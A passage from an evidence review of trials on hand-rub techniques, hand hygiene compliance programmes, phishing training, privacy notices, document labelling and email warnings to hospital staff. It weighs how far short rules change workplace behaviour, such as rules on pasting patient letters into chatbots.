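Price and colleagues also describe a trial of the CDC's version in Singapore, by Chow and colleagues (2012). Doctors and nurses who used it took 26 seconds, compared with 38.5 seconds for the six steps. The six steps removed slightly more bacteria, though this could be due to chance. The results lean towards the long technique in both trials of the vaguer instruction, but not in the two trials of the more specific one. Four trials with different products and methods are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits the evidence on editing instructions, where specific wording led to better work than vague wording.

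Chen, Li and colleagues ran a crossover trial with 240 health workers on ten hospital wards in November and December 2023. According to *Clinical Effectiveness of a 3-Step Versus a 6-Step Hand Hygiene Technique* (2024), staff did better on every measure of compliance with the three-step technique, and preferred it. It took them a median of 16 seconds, compared with 32.5 seconds for six steps. The reduction in bacteria did not differ significantly between the two techniques.

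A routine can also be improved without shortening it. The review by Price and colleagues includes a 2017 laboratory study in which Pires and others kept all six steps but moved the fingertips from last to first. The 16 participants had about a sixth as many bacteria on their hands as after the usual order. The review also includes a study by Widmer and colleagues (2007), who trained staff at a Swiss geriatric hospital in the full six steps. The share using the proper technique rose from 31% to 74%, and the reduction in bacteria also grew. The study had no comparison group, and Reilly and colleagues warn that such gains fade without refresher training, but it is evidence that people can learn a long routine if somebody teaches it properly.

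The WHO commissioned the review by Price and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Glasgow trial. They found nine studies up to February 2021 and rated all of them at high risk of bias. The studies differed so much in the amount of alcohol, the product and the rubbing time that the reviewers could not combine the results, and they judged the evidence on the best technique inconclusive. In their report on a meeting of 42 specialists in Geneva in September 2023, Tartari and colleagues describe the three steps as easier to remember and promote, but say there is still no consensus on the ideal technique.

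### From bacteria to infections

None of these trials shows that a shorter technique leads to fewer infections. Fewer bacteria on a nurse's hands should mean less risk for the next patient, but researchers don't know how few is few enough. Tartari and colleagues describe a hypothesis, based partly on a laboratory study with *E. coli*, that a hundredfold reduction would be enough to prevent transmission. The typical reduction in Basel was about tenfold with either technique. If the hypothesis is right, the choice between three and six steps may matter less than the fact that staff do neither very thoroughly.

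Chen and colleagues compared infection rates and found no significant difference, but their trial was probably too small to detect one. At 4.8 infections per 1,000 patient-days, a rate recorded in one American hospital, ten wards of 20 patients each would have about 29 infections in a month. If a better technique prevented 15% of them, there would be about four fewer infections, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

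The main outcome of the Easy Hands trial in Bogotá was the time until a patient's first hospital infection. Hospital units used three steps and then six, or the other way round. Syfrah's *NCT07593417* (2026), another copy of a registry record, lists 1,027 participants and gives the trial dates as September to October 2025, but includes no results. The researchers registered the trial in April 2026, after it had finished, so the record can't show that they chose the outcome and the analysis before they saw the data.

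SIMPLIFY, the larger follow-up to the Basel trial, will randomly assign wards at hospitals in several countries. Its organisers first submitted it to the registry in 2019. When they last updated the record, in January 2025, they had not begun recruiting and planned to run the trial from December 2025 to December 2026. They plan to measure compliance with timing and technique, and the duration of each rub. The trial could show whether the improvement in timing also occurs outside Basel, but its planned outcomes do not include infections.

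There is better evidence that cleaning hands more often reduces infections, whatever the technique. *Multimodal Hand Hygiene Interventions and Clinical Healthcare-Associated Infection Outcomes* covers 12 non-randomised studies, most with favourable results. At the American hospital, infections fell by 31% over three years, from 4.8 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Without random assignment, though, infections may have fallen for other reasons. At nine English hospitals with a safety programme, the use of soap and alcohol rub rose and infections fell substantially, but much the same happened at nine similar hospitals without the programme. *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital* (Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues, 2015) describes that evaluation and a Canadian trial that randomly assigned 30 hospital units. Compliance was only about 6 percentage points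 higher in the units that received the trial's programme, and patients picked up the resistant bacterium MRSA at similar rates in both groups.

### What raises compliance once staff know the rule

People may not follow a rule even if it is memorable. A WHO review found that, before any campaign to improve hand hygiene, health workers cleaned their hands on average on only 38.7% of the occasions that required it. Luangasanatip and colleagues looked for what changes this rate. They found 41 studies of sufficient quality, six of them randomised trials, and combined some of the results in a network meta-analysis, which compares programmes indirectly when no study has tested them side by side. For example, if one study compares A with B and another compares B with C, researchers can estimate how A compares with C.

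The WHO's standard package has five parts. The hospital puts alcohol rub or sinks within reach of the bedside, trains staff, observes them and tells them their compliance rates, puts up reminders, and has its leaders make hand hygiene a visible priority. Some hospitals add goals, rewards or ways of holding individuals and units accountable.

Compared with no programme, the standard package multiplied the odds of cleaning hands by about 6.5, and the package with additions by about 11.8. If compliance started at 40%, it would rise to about 81% and 89% respectively. These estimates are very uncertain. For the standard package, the plausible range runs from 51% to 96%. The estimates for a single measure, such as training alone, are compatible with no effect or even harm. Individual trials of training had mixed results. In China, teaching nurses raised compliance before patient contact by about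 33 percentage points, whereas a series of lectures in surgical intensive care produced no detectable improvement.

The clearest comparison comes from a Dutch trial by Huis and colleagues, which randomly assigned 67 wards in three hospitals to a standard package or an expanded one. The expanded package added team goals, coaching sessions, and the involvement of ward managers and staff role models. The standard wards did not receive the package's leadership component, so leadership was one of the differences between the groups. Compliance rose from 23% to 42% with the standard package and from 20% to 53% with the expanded one, and both groups kept their gains six months later. The expanded package cost about $1,061 per 1,000 bed-days, 20% more than the standard one.

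The added elements changed what colleagues and managers expected, but did not make the rule shorter or easier to remember. The extra gain of 14 percentage points is slightly larger than the 11-point gap in timing between the two techniques in Basel. The comparison is loose because the Dutch wards started from a much lower level and had more room to improve. Staff there still missed nearly half of the occasions afterwards.

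Such programmes also depend on wards carrying them out. In a British trial by Fuller and colleagues, which combined feedback with goal setting, only 33 of the 60 enrolled wards put the programme into practice. Those 33 wards improved by 10 to 18 percentage points. When the researchers analysed every ward as originally assigned, they found a gain of 7 to 9 points in intensive care and detected none on wards for elderly patients.

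Lighter measures seem to do less. In *Improving compliance with COVID-19 guidance*, Arroyos-Calvera, Drouvelis and colleagues (2023) tested three such measures over 12 weeks in summer 2020 at a research centre run by the University of Birmingham and Rolls-Royce, where about 75 people worked on site. The staff already had simple rules, such as keeping two metres apart and following a one-way system. The researchers first sent daily emails saying that most colleagues believed people should eat lunch at their desks or outdoors and follow the one-way system. Later they invited staff to sign a pledge, and then to draw safety posters, which the centre displayed. They left weeks with no intervention between these measures for comparison.

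Employees reported each day how well they and their colleagues had complied. The emails slightly raised self-reported compliance in the first week, but the effect was gone by the second. The pledge did not change self-reported compliance, though people rated their colleagues' compliance a little higher. The posters had a small effect for a week. By the end of the study, reported compliance was no different from the start.

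Employees already rated themselves 6.2 out of 7 on average, which left little room for improvement. They gave their colleagues 5.6, which suggests that some overrated themselves. The researchers therefore weighed the hand sanitiser in 20 dispensers every working day, and found that the interventions had almost no effect on how much people used. Sanitiser use is a more objective measure than a questionnaire, but it is a poor test of the emails, because employees could follow both messages, which were about lunch and walking routes, without using a dispenser.

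## Trials of phishing training and its simpler forms

A computer can record whether staff follow rules about email, whereas checking whether nurses follow a rule usually requires an observer on the ward. Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Many employers send their own staff harmless imitations, called simulated phishing, and record who clicks on the link. Employees who click often land on a web page that tells them about the mistake and teaches them to recognise such messages, a method called embedded phishing training.

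Someone who clicks a simulated phishing link has failed to comply, but the click harms nobody. Some trials also record whether people then enter a password, which is closer to what an attacker wants. None of the trials below counted real break-ins.

Click rates depend heavily on the lure, the story in the message. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found that 1.8% of recipients at a Californian health organisation clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June could see a large fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. A trial therefore needs a group without training. If researchers choose that group at random and send it the same messages, the lure affects both groups equally, and any difference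 between them must come from the training or from chance.

### A routine on top of the rules

The closest comparison between a short routine and more detailed teaching comes from an American university. In *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques*, Jensen, Dinger and colleagues (2017) studied 355 students, faculty and staff. Some received more of the usual rule-based training, which teaches people to look for warning signs such as odd sender addresses. Others received what the researchers called mindfulness training, which taught them to pause over a message and consider what it was asking them to do before they acted.

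In *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training*, Robinson describes the routine as "stop, think, check." "Stop" means not replying out of habit. "Think" means examining the message and the request. "Check" means confirming, usually by telephone, that the request is genuine before complying. Asking a colleague can also help.

Ten days after the training, the researchers sent the participants generic and customised phishing messages. People who had learned the routine were better at avoiding them than people who had been given more rules. The routine particularly helped people who were already confident that they could spot phishing, and those who reported paying little attention to email or seeing little risk on the internet. This fits the idea that the routine works by making people pay more attention.

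Two later accounts of the trial present its results differently but roughly agree. According to Robinson, about 24% of untrained participants fell for the attack, compared with 11.8% after rule-based training and 7.5% after mindfulness training. *How mindfulness can help prevent hacks, and four more cybersecurity tips* (Newman, 2018) quotes Ryan Wright, one of the researchers, who put the improvement over traditional training at about 38%. That is close to Robinson's figures, where the fall from 11.8% to 7.5% is 4.3 percentage points, or 36% of the starting figure. The 38% sounds more impressive because it leaves out how few people in either group fell for the attack.

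The accounts also disagree about who took part. Greene (2021), in *Mindfulness and Phishing Resistance*, describes students divided into two halves, while Newman describes a large organisation with an additional untrained group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which summarises the trial in a review of earlier work, also reports the extra group and says its members only completed a survey. Calling this group "untrained" is misleading, because it missed only the latest training. All 355 participants were familiar with phishing and regularly received rule-based guidance.

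The trial therefore tested a short routine as an addition to detailed rules, and cannot show what would happen if it replaced them. The routine depends on the rules, because being told to "think" is of little use to someone who doesn't know what a suspicious message looks like. Similarly, a receptionist who pauses before pasting a letter into a chatbot still needs to know which chatbot the hospital has approved. On Robinson's figures, another round of rule-based training halved the share of people who fell for the attack, so repeating the rules was useful too.

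The trial was also small. The researchers delivered each kind of training either as text alone or with graphics, and the format made no difference to the results. If they divided the participants evenly among these four conditions and the survey group, about 142 people received each kind of training, and the gap between 11.8% and 7.5% amounts to about six people.

A later experiment, *Learning not to take the bait* (Nguyen, Jensen and Day, 2023), tested how long the advantage lasts. It again compared the routine with rule-based training and with no anti-phishing training. Participants received simulated phishing emails after one week and eight weeks. They also sorted genuine emails from fraudulent ones straight after the training and again ten weeks later.

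The sorting test matters because people can avoid phishing either by getting better at telling fraudulent messages from genuine ones or by becoming suspicious of everything. A receptionist who deleted every unexpected email would never fall for phishing, but would also lose messages from patients. After about two months, people who had learned the routine were better at telling the messages apart than those who had learned rules. They were also less likely to fall for the simulated attacks, and they were no more suspicious overall.

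Nguyen's thesis, *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, appears to describe the same experiment and reports 453 undergraduate participants. Those taught the routine were better at telling messages apart after training and kept some of that advantage, but the ability faded at a similar rate in both groups. Some participants kept practising after they had mastered the task, which made them less likely to fall for phishing whichever training they had received.

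The results are encouraging for a short routine, but Jensen worked on both experiments and both took place at universities. Undergraduates who have agreed to be trained are unlike staff with people waiting to be served.

### A year's training in San Diego

Ho and colleagues tested training on a much larger scale at UC San Diego Health, whose staff include doctors, nurses and administrators. Between January and October 2023, the organisation sent simulated phishing to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds, using ten different messages. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page that was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the message they had just clicked on.

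Every employee also had to complete a yearly security course with videos and quizzes. The researchers found no significant link between how recently people had completed it and how likely they were to click. Those who had finished within the previous month did about as well as those who were overdue. The organisation set course dates by the anniversary of each person's last course, not at random, but that date probably has little to do with how careful someone is. The study compared only recent and older training, so it cannot show how people would behave if they had never taken the course.

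The training pages helped, but not much. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the four training groups than in the control group, or about 17 fewer people clicking for every 1,000 who received a message. The table gives the results for six of the ten messages.

| Subject of the message | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
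| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

No version of the training was consistently the best, and the differences between lures were much larger than the differences between groups. The average understates how much the training pages helped the people who saw them. Embedded training reaches only those who click, and fewer than 10% clicked in the first month, so many employees in the training groups saw no training. Missing those employees is also a weakness of the method, because people who avoid one message may fall for the next. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

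Employees who did reach a training page rarely read it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. Between 37% and 51%, depending on the version of the training, were recorded as lasting no time, although software that blocks web scripts may account for some of these. Employees reached the end and pressed the button to acknowledge the training on only 24% of visits. They didn't seem tired of it, since they completed the page about as often on later visits as on the first.

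Among employees randomly assigned to interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later message than those who had not. This result looks much better for detailed teaching, but employees chose whether to finish the training. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, as may the Glasgow staff who completed all six steps of the hand rub.

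Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If careful people were simply more likely to finish, those who completed the static page should also have done better, and they didn't. The argument has some merit, but the interactive page took more effort to finish. It required an answer to every question, whereas the static page only required scrolling down and pressing a button. Employees completed the general static version on 33% of visits and the general interactive version on only 16%. The people who finished the interactive page may therefore have been unusually careful.

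Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional static session completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking again. Only employees who keep clicking can complete several sessions, so the training may not have caused the increase. The researchers suspect that the content contributed, because the pattern did not appear with interactive training.

### When everyone has to finish the course

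If people don't read the material, an employer could make the training compulsory. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial of compulsory training at an American financial technology company. One group of about 6,000 employees watched videos and took a quiz. Another group of the same size did the same and then worked through interactive exercises with sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 had no training until after the test. Within three months of the training, each employee received one simulated phishing email.

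The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. Because the control group had only 462 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one in San Diego.

The comparison between the two kinds of training is far more precise because both groups were large. Click rates were 10.6% with the videos and quiz alone and 10.4% with the exercises added. The fuller course had no noticeable advantage in this trial, but the comparison did not test a short rule, since both groups took a course.

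### A training page that may have backfired

Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), of ETH Zurich, found in *Phishing in Organizations* that voluntary training could be worse than none. They studied 14,733 employees of a large company whose businesses included shops, transport and financial services. Over 15 months from July 2019, each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for one. The page explained the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it.

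Employees in the training half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In the training half, 801 employees clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half without training.

A questionnaire suggested a possible reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company's software had caught a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this is only weak evidence.

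This result conflicts with the small benefit found in San Diego. The two studies used different pages and messages at different companies, and emails arrived every month in San Diego but about every two months at the Swiss company. If training helps mostly by reminding people, and the effect wears off within weeks, a study with long gaps between emails might miss it.

### Teaching or reminding

Besides teaching, an embedded training page shows people that they made a mistake, reminds them that phishing exists, and may make them worry about what their manager will think. In most trials, the control group receives none of this, so a benefit could come from any part of the experience, including parts that take two seconds to absorb.

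Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these parts at a company with around 60,000 employees in Switzerland. In a six-week experiment in 2021, 4,554 employees each received three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. The researchers randomly varied what happened after an employee entered login details on the fake website. Some employees saw a training page. Others received an email from the IT department the next morning, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Some received both, and a control group was not told about the mistake.

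The table covers employees who fell for at least one of the three emails by entering login details. Each group had between 127 and 151 such employees.

| Response to a mistake | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Each of the three responses did significantly better than no response. The warning email worked as well as the training page at stopping people from entering login details, and better at stopping clicks. Adding the page to the email brought no detectable improvement. The numbers are small, since 7.9% of the control group is ten people and 0.7% of the training group is one.

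Interviews with 25 employees help explain the result. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they had not read it, often because they were busy or already understood what had happened. The few who did read it felt they already knew the advice, although they had fallen for all three emails. Many valued the tests as reminders to stay alert. Because the interviewees were volunteers, they may have been kinder about the exercise than their colleagues would have been, but their accounts fit the short visits to the training page that Ho and colleagues measured.

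Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works through the periodic reminder, not the training content. This is plausible, but the warning also threatened a consequence, and the employee's manager received a copy. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder by itself. Anyone in the warning group who failed twice also had to go through the training material, which could have affected their response to the third email.

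Punishment can change behaviour. *Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kim and others at a manufacturing company. Employees who fell for a simulated attack received a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the internal network, had to explain themselves in writing, and were told that their appraisal might suffer. The share who fell for a second attack was 25 percentage points lower than among those who went unpunished. Few employers would want to treat staff like this, and doing so in a clinic might stop people admitting mistakes. In the Swiss experiment, offering employees a reward, a box of chocolates, for reporting phishing did not lead them to report more of it.

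The experiment also tested whether people learn best right after a mistake. Some employees received the training material the following morning, when they might have had more time, and they did as well as those who saw it immediately. So an employer who finds a patient's name in a chatbot prompt might lose little by waiting until the clinic closes to talk to the person who typed it.

### Feedback two weeks before the next test

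Bender and colleagues tested feedback with around 11,000 employees of a health company in Florida in 2021 and 2022. Each employee received two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart. The researchers randomly chose which employees would get feedback on their response to the first email.

Employees in the feedback group who fell for the first email immediately saw a notice that it was a test, with tips and advice to report suspicious messages. Of these, 40% fell for the second email, compared with 50% of those who got no notice. This effect is larger than the one in San Diego, but it was measured two weeks later and only among people who had fallen for the first email. The San Diego figure is an average over the whole workforce, including employees who had never clicked and so had never seen a training page.

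Most employees neither clicked on the first email nor reported it. A week later, those in the feedback group received little more than a reminder with one instruction: a message that congratulated them on not falling for the email and stressed the importance of reporting. In this group, 20% fell for the second email, against 22% of those who received no message, and the share who reported it rose from 7% to 10%. Both differences are statistically significant, although nine out of ten people still didn't report the email.

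The trial cannot show which part of the feedback helped, because the notice told people about their mistake, gave practical tips, and may also have made them worry about being caught again. It also cannot show how long the improvement lasted, because there was only one follow-up test. Feedback may act as a reminder that fades, which would explain why it did well over two weeks in Florida and over six weeks in Switzerland but not over 15 months. This is a guess, since these trials differ in many other ways.

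### Clicks that halved without a comparison group

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement from training. Throughout 2024, the study followed just over 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Staff received about one simulated phishing email a month, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

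The researchers conclude that continuous training halved the risk, but they had no untrained group for comparison. Everyone took part in the training programme, and the researchers randomly assigned employees to 30 groups only to vary which emails they received and when.

Several other things changed during the year, and any of them could move the monthly failure rate by several points. The researchers used 31 different emails, and the share of recipients who fell for each one ranged from none to 36%. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday and some emails went unanswered.

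Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of those who fell for one email never did so again, which they attribute to the immediate feedback. But this figure is not evidence of learning, because mistakes were so rare that most people would have avoided a second one even if they had learned nothing. Over the year, 5.1% of the emails led to an unsafe action. If every employee received ten emails and always had a 5.1% chance of falling for each one, about 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those would do so only once. The reported 70% is slightly lower, perhaps because some people are more easily fooled than others.

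It is hard to credit training with a fall of 4.3 percentage points over a year when trials with a control group found differences of a point or two across the workforce, or none at all. This does not prove that the programme failed. The training was compulsory and frequent, and staff may well have become more careful.

### Short warnings and detailed ones

Most of these trials compared training with no training, or one kind of training with another. The 2022 Swiss study also compared a short instruction with a longer one. A third of the employees saw a short banner across the top of the simulated phishing emails, saying that the message looked suspicious and advising care. Another third saw a banner that also listed the reasons for suspicion, such as a sender's name that didn't match the address. The rest saw no banner.

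Employees clicked 3,964 times without a banner, 1,427 times with the short one and 1,289 times with the detailed one. Both banners cut clicks by about two-thirds, a far larger effect than training had in any of the large trials. Lain and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the short and detailed banners.

The company put the banners only on its simulated phishing emails, so employees could have learned that a banner always meant a fake. In ordinary use, an email filter also flags some genuine messages, and people might start to ignore the banners. More importantly, the banner appeared on the suspicious message itself, so employees didn't have to remember a rule or recognise that it applied. That makes it more like a notice inside a chatbot's window than a slogan that staff learn in a meeting.

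A short rule without this help can fail completely. Bender and colleagues describe an experiment by Junger, Montoya and Overink with 290 visitors to a Dutch shopping district. Some received a leaflet that briefly explained phishing and told them never to share personal or banking information with anyone. The researchers then asked all the visitors for their email address and nine digits of their bank account number. Overall, 79% gave an email address and 44% gave the digits, and the leaflet made no difference, even though people had only just received it. Perhaps they didn't think the rule applied to a researcher with a questionnaire.

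Weak results for phishing training are therefore no evidence that a short rule would protect people better. They do show that busy employees skip much of the detail employers give them, and they suggest that a reminder may provide much of the benefit. But the stop-think-check routine went to people who already had detailed guidance, and the Swiss warning emails included a threat. None of these trials replaced one group's detailed course with a short rule. To test that, an employer would have to assign staff at random to the course, the short rule or neither, and send all of them the same messages for several months.

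## Experiments on handling personal and confidential data

Data-handling rules cover what staff themselves do with the information they hold, whereas phishing training aims to stop them from giving outsiders access. The rules usually require staff to recognise which information is sensitive, use only as much of it as the task needs, send it only to permitted places, and report mistakes.

The receptionist with the patient's letter has to recognise that it can identify someone even with the name removed. Using only what the task needs means not reading the rest of the record out of curiosity. To send the letter only to permitted places, the receptionist has to know which chatbot the hospital has approved and choose the right patient when an address list has two called Smith. Reporting a mistake can be embarrassing, and perhaps risky.

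Researchers have studied some of these demands much more than others. The closest evidence on reporting is still the Florida phishing trial, in which a short message led a few more employees to report suspicious emails.

### Three meanings of "simple"

People who want a simple data rule may want less text, fewer decisions for staff, or help at the moment staff act so that they don't have to remember the rule.

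A rule can be simple in one of these ways and difficult in another. "Share patient information only where appropriate" is short but leaves every decision to the receptionist. If software blocks any prompt that contains an NHS number, the receptionist has nothing to decide, even if the policy behind the block is 20 pages long. A warning that appears when the receptionist presses Enter comes at the right moment, but it adds a decision about whether to heed it.

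The earlier trials differ in the same way. The three-step hand rub in Basel gave staff fewer things to do, while the Swiss email banners helped people at the moment they had to act.

### Shorter and clearer privacy notices

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether simpler text makes people more careful with information. They hired a market research firm to run a survey on risky sexual behaviour and randomly varied its privacy notice. They presented the survey as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*). Each respondent saw one of six versions of the notice, and a control group saw a blank screen.

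All six versions described the same alarming policy. Chilton said the best-practice version told people that the researchers would sell their data, give it to insurers and not lock it up. The versions differed in how closely they followed the usual advice on clear writing, such as using informative titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font. The researchers also tested a short "warning label" that listed only the practices people would least expect, according to the abstract of an earlier draft in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn't Help*.

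The simplified notices had little or no effect on how well respondents understood the policy, how much sensitive information they gave away, or what rights they thought they had. Respondents were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen a blank screen.

The researchers had expected this result, and Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that such notices don't work. To reduce suspicion of bias, they sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting the data.

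One likely reason for the result is that people rarely read these documents. Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study of the browsing records of more than 90,000 American households, in which only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. Halving the agreement's length would help the others only if it persuaded them to open it.

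Even people who read closely may not take in the wording. University of Chicago Law School also describes an experiment in which Kugler and Strahilevitz asked 1,441 American users of email and social media to read extracts from privacy policies about face recognition at Facebook and email scanning at Google. Some read older, vague wording and others read newer, explicit wording. The level of detail made no measurable difference, despite evidence that participants had read the text carefully. Many thought they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the text was vague. Strahilevitz suggests that ordinary readers rely on their experience and existing beliefs, whereas lawyers concentrate on the wording. The experiment varied how specific the text was, so it doesn't test the effect of length on its own.

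Other evidence on shortening is less discouraging. The UK government commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, to run six online experiments on contract terms and privacy policies. In its guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), the team lists shorter terms and simpler language among techniques with mixed evidence, ranking them above expandable summaries and emoji, which have little or no support.

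All these people were consumers making decisions about their own information, not employees. An employer can require staff to read a rule, practise it with them and hold them responsible for breaking it. A workplace rule is also easier to act on than a privacy notice, because it sets out what readers should do, while a notice mostly describes what a company will do. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result is therefore weak evidence about short workplace rules. Still, it gives employers a reason to doubt that cutting an AI policy from ten pages to one will change behaviour by itself.

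### Fewer labels and fewer steps

Many employers ask staff to label the documents they write by sensitivity, for example as public, internal or confidential. The author makes the difficult decision once, and colleagues only have to read the label to know where the document may go. But if the author chooses the wrong label, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake.

Some figures on labelling accuracy come from American military secrets, which have only three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 235 classified documents and found classification errors in 119 (51%). Most errors put information at too high a level, though about 10% of the documents had some information at too low a level. The auditors generally blamed defence agencies for giving poor guidance, or contractors' employees for not following the guidance.

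In 2006 GAO reviewed 111 documents from five offices serving the US Secretary of Defense. It questioned the classification decision for 29 (26%) and found at least one marking error on 92 (83%). More than half of the documents had several marking errors. The sample was not representative of the whole department, and a decision that an auditor questions isn't always wrong. But staff seem to have had more trouble with the markings than with the choice of level. A scheme with three levels can still be complicated if staff have to follow a detailed marking procedure.

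There is little evidence on whether fewer labels would help. Both audits counted errors under an existing scheme, and neither compared it with a simpler one. Fewer categories give staff fewer boundaries to get wrong, but each category covers a wider mix of documents, and cautious staff may put nearly everything in the strictest one. Most of the errors in the 1981 audit were on the side of caution, which suggests that this risk is real. If "confidential" covers both a lunch rota and a child-protection report, staff may stop taking the label seriously.

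Using fewer categories also can't make up for a lack of subject knowledge. *RedactionBench* (2026) asked 85 Americans with university degrees to decide what to remove from documents before sharing them. Participants could only redact a detail or leave it, although the researchers sorted details into three classes. The researchers left out structured documents because judging them requires subject expertise, even though participants could look up unfamiliar terms on the web. Similarly, a receptionist who doesn't know that a drug is mainly used to treat HIV won't recognise that its name in a clinic letter is sensitive, whether the employer uses two labels or five.

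Software can also reduce decisions by carrying out some of the steps. *Private Webmail 2.0* (2015) tested a tool that adds encryption to Gmail, so that only the intended recipient can read a message. Its 51 participants carried out 306 tasks, and sensitive information leaked in six of them (2%), compared with 10% in a study of an earlier design. The improvement is large, but the two rates come from separate studies, and the redesign may have changed several things at once.

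The researchers also compared a version that encrypted messages automatically with one that left this step to the user. The difference in mistakes was negligible, but there were so few mistakes that the study could hardly have detected a real difference. The mistakes themselves are more informative. Two participants sent sensitive information without ever starting the tool, and another didn't restart it after refreshing the Gmail page. Automatic encryption couldn't help them, because they weren't using the tool. Similarly, safeguards inside an approved chatbot don't protect a letter that the receptionist pastes into another chatbot.

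Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, ran a field experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that small amounts of extra effort in navigating the options affected how well the students' choices protected their privacy. If this also holds for staff, an employer might prevent some mistakes by making the approved chatbot the easiest one to open.

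### A warning on the night of the breach

The largest effect in research on data handling comes from a hospital that emailed staff on the night they opened a record without authorisation. Hospital employees can often open the records of patients they aren't treating. Earlier research cited in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) found that such access accounts for about a quarter of breaches of health information in the United States. The head of the American health privacy regulator, quoted in The Hospitalist, says that health organisations must ensure staff can see only the patient information they need for their jobs.

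Jiang and colleagues studied a large academic medical centre that already had a short, specific rule. Employees could not open the records of relatives, friends, coworkers or other acquaintances without prior written authorisation. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system identified 444 medical staff who had opened a patient's record without permission and without being involved in the patient's care. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access but did not email the other 225.

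The email said the centre had identified the employee as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The centre disciplined nobody until the study was over.

| Outcome by the end of July | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who did it again | 4 of 219 (2%) | 90 of 225 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |
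| Further accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The study's title calls it a "nonrandomized controlled trial", but Jiang and colleagues also write that the centre "randomly selected" the employees it warned, and the registry entry copied in Veeva's *The effectiveness of email alerting on reducing employees unauthorized access* describes a randomised trial. The researchers don't explain how the centre made the selection, so it is safer to assume that the two groups may have differed from the start, for example because someone chose to warn the employees who seemed most likely to listen.

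Such a difference could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Of the 94 people who opened a record again, 90 were in the group that received no warning, although that group included only about half of the participants. If the email had no effect, something else would have to account for that imbalance.

There are other reasons for caution. The study took place at one centre. Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies Culbertson as chief executive and co-founder of the company, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists Protenus as the study's lead sponsor. The article's account of its statistics includes a comparison of Medicaid costs between hospitals, which has nothing to do with the study and presumably comes from another paper. This doesn't change the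 counts in the table, but it suggests that nobody checked the text very carefully. The monitoring system could also count only what it detected, and an employee who had received a warning might have asked a colleague to look instead.

Jiang and colleagues describe the email as 95% effective because 2% of the employees who received it repeated the offence, compared with 40% of those who did not receive it. The 95% figure excludes the first offence, which prompted the email. If we count every unauthorised access, the average per employee was 58% lower in the group that received the email. This is still a large effect, but relying on such emails would do little to protect a patient from the first intrusion.

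In the group without a warning, 96% of the further accesses involved the same patient as the first. This suggests that most of these employees were following one person's case, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's, rather than browsing records in general. The email seems to have stopped people from returning to that record. The study offers much less evidence that employees became more careful with everyone's information, because there were only 13 further accesses to other patients' records, all in the unwarned group.

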